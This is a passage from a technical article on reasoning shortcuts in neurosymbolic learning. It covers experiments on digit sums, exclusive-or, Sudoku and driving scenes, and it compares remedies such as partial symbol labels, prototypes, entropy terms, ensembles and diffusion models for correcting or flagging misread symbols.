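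Gao and Jiang therefore ran an experiment closer to normal practice, with 1,024 pictures of birds and cats in 256 bags. They trained every layer of the network, starting from 32 initial networks and training each one twice from the same weights. One run used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes plain gradient steps on small batches, and the other used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. All 32 Adam runs fitted every count, as did 28 of the SGD runs. In each of the 28 pairs where both runs succeeded, the two trained networks labelled some pictures differently, with a median of 90 disagreements out of 1,024.

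Part of that disagreement comes from the settings, because Gao and Jiang had looked for learning rates that fitted the counts but produced more wrong labels. With learning rates chosen only for how well they fitted the counts, the optimisers still never agreed completely, but they disagreed on a median of 30 pictures. Their accuracy on new pictures differed by a median of 0.35 percentage points instead of 4.1.

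The table compares the successful runs with networks trained on the true labels. The accuracies are averages on new pictures.

| Training | Wrong training labels | Symbol accuracy | Correct counts in new bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, SGD | 10.6% | 84.7% | 57.6% |
| Counts, Adam | 7.7% | 87.5% | 63.9% |
| True labels, Adam | 0% | 94.9% | 81.9% |

Symbol accuracy on new pictures fell by about one percentage point for each extra percentage point of wrong training labels. All the count-trained networks in the table had fitted every training count, so checking those counts would not have revealed the loss. Of the 64 networks trained on counts, 49 finished with $E$ above one half. Raising the learning rate again and running another 256 updates changed none of their training labels. This suggests that something like lock-in also happens outside the theorem's conditions.

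### When only the true labels fit

Symbols are identifiable if the true ones are the only ones that fit. Training can still fail to recover them, and Gao and Jiang use sums of pairs to show why. Suppose a picture of a bird counts as 0 and a picture of a cat as 1. Two birds add up to 0 and two cats to 2, so the sum determines both labels. A mixed pair adds up to 1 whichever picture is the bird, so the sum leaves the order open. If every picture also appears in a pair of its own kind, only the true labels satisfy all the sums.

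Abduction, however, treats each pair separately. When the network leans the wrong way on both pictures of a mixed pair, the reversed order gets more weight and the pair strengthens the error. Pairs of the same kind push the other way. Suppose the network gives every picture the same probability $s$ of the wrong label, and let mixed pairs carry a share $\rho$ of the training weight. The loss is

$$L(s) = -2(1-\rho)\log(1-s) - \rho \log\big(s^2 + (1-s)^2\big).$$

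For $\rho = 0.9$ this gives:

| Probability of the wrong label | 0 | 0.5 | 0.565 | 0.885 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0 | 0.762 | 0.775 | 0.637 | 0.939 |

The loss is lowest at the true labels, but it also has a local minimum at 0.885, separated from them by a local maximum at 0.565. A network that starts beyond 0.565 settles at 0.885. It can't reach 1 because the mixed pairs are satisfied there and no longer move it in that direction, while the other pairs still move it back.

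The hump and the dip are the solutions of

$$2s^2 - (2 + \rho)\,s + 1 = 0,$$

which exist only if $\rho \ge 2\sqrt{2} - 2 \approx 0.828$. Below that value, Gao and Jiang proved that exact training recovers every label from any starting point, provided that the features allow the final layer to label each picture independently and that all pictures appear in equally many mixed pairs. If every pair counts equally, four mixed pairs per picture are safe and five are not.

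They tested this on three sets of 256 pictures, with one pair of the same kind and eight mixed pairs for each picture, and 32 random starting points per set. At $\rho = 0.90$, all 96 runs recovered every label. At $\rho = 0.98$, 71 runs recovered every label and the other 25 ended with every label reversed. This may be because the formula puts the hump at 0.510 when $\rho = 0.98$, so a slight initial lean in the wrong direction is enough to reverse the labels.

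Clues can also be scarce without a weight of 0.98, which may look contrived. When all pairs counted equally and only 32 of the 256 pictures appeared in a pair of their own kind, 37 of 96 runs ended fully reversed, although the sums still determined every label.

Unlike a reasoning shortcut, this failure leaves some outcomes wrong. A fully reversed network gets every mixed pair right and every other pair wrong, which in the main experiment means 1,024 correct sums out of 1,152, or 89%. More training would not have fixed the remaining errors, though someone who saw only the outcome accuracy might take the network for a decent model that was still improving. After more than 11 million updates, all 25 reversed runs had entered a region from which, by a further proof, they could only converge to the reversed state. Temporarily lowering $\rho$ to 0.80, which removes the dip, corrected all 25.

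Zombori and colleagues had found a similar failure in a smaller problem. They gave a network the same input twice, once with the acceptable labels A and B and once with A and C, so that only A fits both. The network started with a preference for B and C. With three possible labels, it always found A. With ten, it missed A in 6 of 30 trials, and with a hundred, it missed A in all 10 trials. With a different loss, which raises the probabilities of the acceptable labels without changing the ratios between them, the network found A reliably.

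Even when only one consistent set of names fits the training data, a network can fit the data by naming things inconsistently. Gao and Jiang trained networks on 4 × 4 Sudoku grids with photographs of four kinds of thing, such as birds and cars, in place of digits. Sudoku's rules allow any renaming of the symbols, so on some grids they revealed the label of one cell. The revealed cells covered all four kinds, so a network that named each kind consistently could fit them only by using the right names. When every grid had a revealed cell, all eight runs learned the right names. When a fifth of the grids had one, only two runs did. The other six satisfied every rule and matched every revealed label on the training grids, but used a different set of names on the grids without a revealed cell. Their symbol accuracies were between 5% and 54%.

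## Ways to correct symbols or flag doubtful ones

Direct symbol labels, such as the revealed cells in Gao and Jiang's Sudoku grids, are the most dependable remedy for wrong symbols and usually the most expensive. Other remedies change the rules, the outcomes, the training loss or the network to need fewer labels or none, but each leaves some wrong mappings in place.

### Labelling some of the symbols

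A system that trains on outcome labels can also use whatever symbol labels it has, by adding their ordinary loss with a weight $\lambda$:

$$L = -\log P(y \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{labelled}} \log p_i(z_i).$$

A few labels can be enough because the rules also use them to determine symbols that aren't labelled. When the only training sums are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, there are 60 mappings that fit. Labelling the 5 also determines the 4, leaving six possible readings of the 3 and 2. Labelling the 3 as well leaves only the correct mapping.

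This works because the network classifies each digit separately. If a network processes a whole street scene at once, labels for scenes with only a pedestrian and scenes with only a red light don't stop it from misclassifying scenes with both. Marconato and colleagues point out that in the worst case people have to label every combination of symbols. The driving task BDD-OIA has 21 yes-or-no symbols, which make about 2.1 million combinations.

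Some developers train a network without symbol labels, then use a few labels to find out what each learned symbol stands for. This corrects a network that consistently swaps 4 and 8, but not one that reads both 0 and 8 as 6, because no single new label for its 6 would be correct for both digits.

Prototypes also need only a handful of labelled examples per symbol. The network turns each example into a vector, and the average of the vectors for symbol $k$ is its prototype $c_k$. The probability of a symbol depends on how close the vector $h(x)$ of a new image lies to each prototype:

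$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert h(x) - c_k \rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert h(x) - c_j \rVert^2}} .$$

Suppose the only two prototypes are a 3 at (0, 0) and an 8 at (2, 0). An image at (0.5, 0) has squared distances of 0.25 and 2.25 from them, so the network assigns it a probability of 0.88 of being a 3. An extra loss trains the network to place the labelled examples near their own prototypes. According to Marconato and colleagues, Andolfi and Giunchiglia showed in 2025 that one labelled example per symbol can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling, provided the images of each symbol form a separate cluster. The images of a symbol such as "obstacle" may not form one cluster. If the labelled obstacles are all parked vans, the network can place fallen trees near the prototype for red lights, and the car will still stop for them.

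### More rules and more tasks

An extra rule requires no labels. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding to the driving rules that red and green lights never show together. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights then breaks this rule whenever someone crosses in front of a green light, so training discourages the mistake. This works only if the data include such scenes and the model recognizes green lights correctly. The rule doesn't correct the opposite mistake, because a model that mistakes every red light for a pedestrian never predicts red and green together and still stops in the right places.

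Takemura and colleagues trace shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, so correcting them this way requires someone to find a new rule that is true and treats the confused symbols differently. Digit addition has no such rule left to add, because the existing rule already defines every sum.

A second outcome that depends on the same symbols can have the same effect. The symbols must then be consistent with both outcomes, as if the two sets of rules were combined. For the task with two sums, we can count the mappings that fit when we are also given each pair's product, or whether its first digit is greater than its second.

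| Outcomes given for each pair | Mappings that fit | Those that give the four digits different names |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60 | 36 |
| Sum and comparison | 15 | 9 |
| Sum and product | 4 | 4 |
| Sum, comparison and product | 1 | 1 |

The comparison rules out reading 3 + 2 as 1 + 4, but a network can still read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6. Given both the sum and the product, the network can still swap 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, because neither depends on the order of the digits. Marconato and colleagues are therefore not quite right that sum and product together leave only the intended mapping. Adding the comparison rules out these swaps. A third pair, a 5 and a 3 with sum 8 and product 15, would also rule them out, since it shares a digit with each of the other pairs.

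This approach requires a second outcome label, and a suitable second task may be hard to find. For the car, driving records from ambulances would help, because ambulance rules treat red lights differently from pedestrians. These records would not help distinguish pedestrians from cyclists if every driver stops for both.

### Keeping different things apart

Several remedies for collapse, where a network gives different things the same name, need no labels. One is reconstruction, which trains a decoder to redraw each image. For the two sums, it removes at most the 24 mappings that reuse a name. The decoder also makes training slower and harder. Redrawing a pedestrian in a street scene requires separating the person from the background, which may require someone to supply boxes or outlines.

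Contrastive training targets the same mappings without a decoder. It trains the network to give an image and a slightly shifted or rotated copy the same symbol, and to give the other images in the batch different symbols. Too much rotation turns a 6 into a 9, and many of the other images show the same digit and should share its symbol. Even when the training works perfectly, the network can swap the symbols for pedestrians and red lights, because the training only requires it to tell them apart.

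An entropy term is cheaper still. It averages the network's probabilities over a batch of $B$ images and rewards an even spread:

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} p_k(x_i), \qquad H = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k .$$

If the digits 2 to 5 are equally common, a network that reads them as 4, 1, 5 and 4 scores 1.04, while any network that gives them four different names scores $\log 4$, or 1.39. Renaming the symbols never changes the score, so a network that swaps them scores as well as one that reads them correctly. The term can also do harm when the true frequencies are uneven. If only one scene in 20 has a pedestrian, the term rewards the network for reporting pedestrians more often than they appear.

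Smoothing keeps the network from becoming certain, for instance by dividing its scores by a temperature. Yang and colleagues derived a bound on shortcut risk for this method, and smoothing rules out every mapping that requires certainty. But a network could give "only a pedestrian" and "only a red light" half the probability each, whichever of the two the image shows, and still predict "stop" with certainty. Smoothing also limits the probability of correct answers. If no digit may have a probability above 0.9, the probability of the unambiguous sum 0 + 0 = 0 cannot exceed 0.81. For the same reason, strong smoothing conflicts with direct labels and with reconstruction, which both favor definite symbols.

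### One object at a time

The strongest remedy without labels is to process each object separately with the same network. This is enough for full digit addition and requires no extra work on MNIST, where each digit is already a separate image. A street scene first needs a detector to find the objects, and the detector's mistakes affect the training. The remedy does not prevent the network from swapping 0 and 1 in exclusive-or or from learning the shortcuts in MNIST-EvenOdd.

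In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues found that no single remedy was enough on MNIST-EvenOdd. Training on sums and products together worked well on digits, with symbol F1 scores between 98 and 99.8. The gains were smaller on driving, where DeepProbLog's symbol F1 was 39.4 with no remedy, 48.1 with an entropy term and 60.5 with symbol labels.

When trained with symbol labels, DeepProbLog did about as well as the perception model trained on those labels alone, so scenes that are hard to read probably cause much of the remaining error. Marconato and colleagues' later overview lists four remedies tried on BDD-OIA (direct labels, prototypes, abduction and entropy terms), none of which removed every shortcut.

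### Labels from pretrained models

A pretrained vision-language model can supply symbol labels at almost no cost. Developers ask it whether a scene shows a pedestrian and train on the answer, or they use its internal features as a starting point. Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to have an effect similar to training with symbol labels and on many tasks, because a model that matches huge numbers of pictures with captions has to separate simple concepts such as colours and shapes.

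Labels need not be very accurate if they are only used to choose between a few mappings. With exclusive-or and a shared perception model, there are two candidates, the intended mapping and the one that swaps 0 and 1. If a pretrained model labels nine digits and each label has an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority favours the intended mapping 98% of the time.

Errors that repeat are worse because more labels only reinforce them. If the model never recognises people in wheelchairs as pedestrians, every label for such a scene is wrong in the same way. Marconato and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Debole and colleagues and one by Wüst and colleagues, in which pretrained models failed to identify some basic visual symbols. The models have changed since then, and a developer needs a sample of human labels to measure the error rate for the symbols in a particular set of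 rules.

When a language model also invents the symbols, some of them may not match the input even when the answers are accurate. In 2025 work that the overview also describes, Stein and colleagues saw this after prompting language models to produce both the symbols for a task and a program that uses them. The result resembles a joint reasoning shortcut, since neither the symbols nor the rules were fixed in advance.

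Pretrained features carry less risk than pretrained labels. Naik and colleagues use encoders such as BLIP-2 and ResNet to judge similarity in their procedure for removing candidates. Adding the procedure to three existing neurosymbolic systems raised accuracy by up to 48%, 53% and 8%, with the largest gain on a task that matches video with text. The gain was about 12% on a task labelled only with the largest of 40 digits. The procedure usually kept the true candidate even when the encoder was untrained. But similarity doesn't determine the symbols' names, so a system could still swap names if the swap fits every outcome.

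A vision-language model learned to use "pedestrian" from the people who wrote its captions, so it has imported the meaning and does not solve the grounding problem by Taddeo and Floridi's condition. Importing meaning is the goal, however, for a system that only has to agree with people, $f(x) = f^*(x)$. It then matters which people the system agrees with. Caption writers may not call someone pushing a bicycle a pedestrian, while a traffic code may, and the rule about stopping for pedestrians uses the code's definition.

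### Why independent predictions cannot express doubt

When no practical remedy removes a shortcut, a system can still flag doubtful symbols. Most neurosymbolic systems can't do this well because, like DeepProbLog, they predict each symbol independently of the others, given the input.

Take exclusive-or, with images of a 0 and a 1 and the outcome 1. Nothing in the data separates the intended reading (0, 1) from the flipped reading (1, 0), so an honest system would give each a probability of 0.5. An independent system that tries to do this gives each image a 50% chance of being a 1, and the probabilities multiply:

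| | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Probability of the outcome 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain and right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Certain and flipped | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent, in doubt | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "Either (0, 1) or (1, 0)" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Other probabilities don't help. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that the first and second image show a 1. To allow both readings, $a$ and $b$ must lie strictly between 0 and 1, and then (1, 1) has probability $ab > 0$. Remaining uncertain therefore gives a worse fit (a loss of $\log 2$ in the third row, against 0 in the first two), so training drives the system to certainty.

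van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that the usual losses push independent predictions towards overconfidence in general. The same group, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained 20 networks on the exclusive-or of handwritten digits. All 20 learned to predict the outcome, and 11 of them had flipped the digits.

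They also proved that independent predictions can express doubt only when the competing readings agree on some symbols and allow every combination of the rest. For example, such predictions can express "there is a red light, and there may or may not be a pedestrian", but not "there is either a pedestrian or a red light, but not both".

Faronius and Dos Martires had argued in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* that the assumption does little harm in practice. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that their test problem has no shortcuts. In it, the outcome is 0 only when both digits are 1, so the pairs with outcome 0 reveal what a 1 looks like, and the rest follows. To compare the two problems, they tried networks that can link the symbols. One chooses directly among the four pairs of digits, and another predicts the first digit and then the second given the first. They also tried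 a loss that is lowest when all candidates are equally probable:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|C(y)|} \sum_{c \,\in\, C(y)} \log P(c \mid x).$$

The table gives symbol accuracy on the problem without shortcuts and calibration error on exclusive-or. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so a network that is 99% confident and right 45% of the time has an error of 54%.

| Network and loss | Symbol accuracy, no shortcuts | Calibration error, exclusive-or |
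|---|---|---|
| Independent digits, usual loss | 99.9% | 55.0% |
| Four pairs, equal-candidates loss | 75.7% | 6.6% |
| One digit after the other, usual loss | 99.9% | 55.0% |
| One digit after the other, equal-candidates loss | 88.8% | 10.2% |

The results partly support both sides. Assuming independence did no harm on the problem without shortcuts, where the network that chose among four pairs did badly because it treats (0, 1) and (1, 0) as unrelated answers. Linking the symbols also did not improve calibration under the usual loss. The network that read one digit after the other came closest to handling both problems, but its best result on each came from a different loss.

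### Ensembles that disagree

Averaging several independent networks can express what one of them cannot. If one network reads the images as (0, 1) and another as (1, 0), the average gives each reading 0.5 and gives nothing to (1, 1). Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, turned this into a training method called bears. It trains the networks one after another, and network $t$ maximises

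$$\log p_t(y \mid x) \;+\; \gamma_1 \, \mathrm{KL}\!\left( p_t \,\Big\|\, \frac{1}{t} \sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j \right) + \gamma_2 \, H(p_t).$$

The first term requires correct outcomes. The second, the KL divergence, measures how much the new network's symbols differ from the ensemble's average. In the exclusive-or example, it is 0 if the second network agrees with the first and $\log 2$ if it is certain of the opposite reading. The last term rewards uncertainty within the network. The second term pushes the networks toward different readings when several fit. If only one fits, the networks have to agree to get the outcomes right, so the ensemble stays confident.

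On MNIST-Half, which has a few sums of the digits 0 to 4, DeepProbLog read about 43% of the digits correctly. Its calibration error was 69% on symbols but only 2% on outcomes, so its confidence in the outcomes didn't reveal the misread digits. An ordinary ensemble, whose networks differ only by chance, reduced the symbol calibration error to 64%, and bears reduced it to 37%. On driving, bears reduced it from 84% to 58%, which is still high. The method needs no symbol labels, but it leaves symbol accuracy about the same, and training time grows with the number of networks, usually five to ten.

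### Revealing symbols step by step

A single network can also represent uncertainty that links several symbols if it fixes one symbol's value before predicting the next. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) start with every symbol masked. The network predicts them all independently from the input, the system reveals some at random according to those predictions, and the network predicts the rest again with the revealed symbols as extra input. In exclusive-or, each digit starts with a 50% chance of being a 1. If the first is revealed as a 0, the network can then give the second a 100% chance of being a 1. Repeated runs produce (0, 1) half the time and (1, 0) the other half. Revealing both digits in the same step would make (1, 1) possible again.

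Since the symbols are unlabelled, training first samples an assignment that fits the outcome label, much as abductive learning does. Part of this assignment is then masked, and the network learns to restore it. A second term in the loss rewards correct outcomes, and a third keeps the network from settling on one assignment too early. To answer a question, the system samples many assignments and takes the most common outcome.

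| Task | Measure | DeepProbLog | bears | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | Symbol accuracy | 42.8% | 43.3% | 71.2% |
| MNIST-Half | Calibration error | 69.4% | 36.8% | 4.6% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Symbol accuracy | 0.4% | 0.5% | 20.3% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Calibration error | 81.0% | 28.8% | 2.6% |
| Driving | Symbol F1 | 10.4 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| Driving | Calibration error | 38.9% | 16.0% | 18.9% |

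The digit results are for a version that encourages doubt only among assignments that fit the outcome. A simpler version read 79.4% of the digits in MNIST-Half correctly, but its calibration error was 37.9%. Only the simpler version has results on driving, where bears was slightly better calibrated than it. The driving figures for DeepProbLog and bears differ from those in the earlier papers, so they are comparable only within this table.

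The higher symbol accuracy on MNIST-Half may not carry over to other tasks. The outcome labels there fit wrong readings of the digits as well as the right one, so something else about the method must have led it to the correct digits. On pairs of digits absent from training, the system got only 28% of the sums right on MNIST-Half and almost none on MNIST-EvenOdd.

### Asking people about the doubtful symbols

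Uncertainty estimates are most useful for choosing which images people should label. If a network swaps 0 and 1 with high confidence, its estimates won't flag any image for checking. An ensemble in which only some members swap the digits has high uncertainty about every image, and a single label resolves it for all of them.

Marconato and colleagues tested this on patterns of coloured shapes. They first trained DeepProbLog with labels for ten red squares, then let it request labels for further objects, starting with those whose symbols had the highest entropy. With bears, symbol accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests. Without it, accuracy levelled off at about 75%, the same as when the objects were chosen at random, because DeepProbLog's confidence did not indicate which symbols were wrong.
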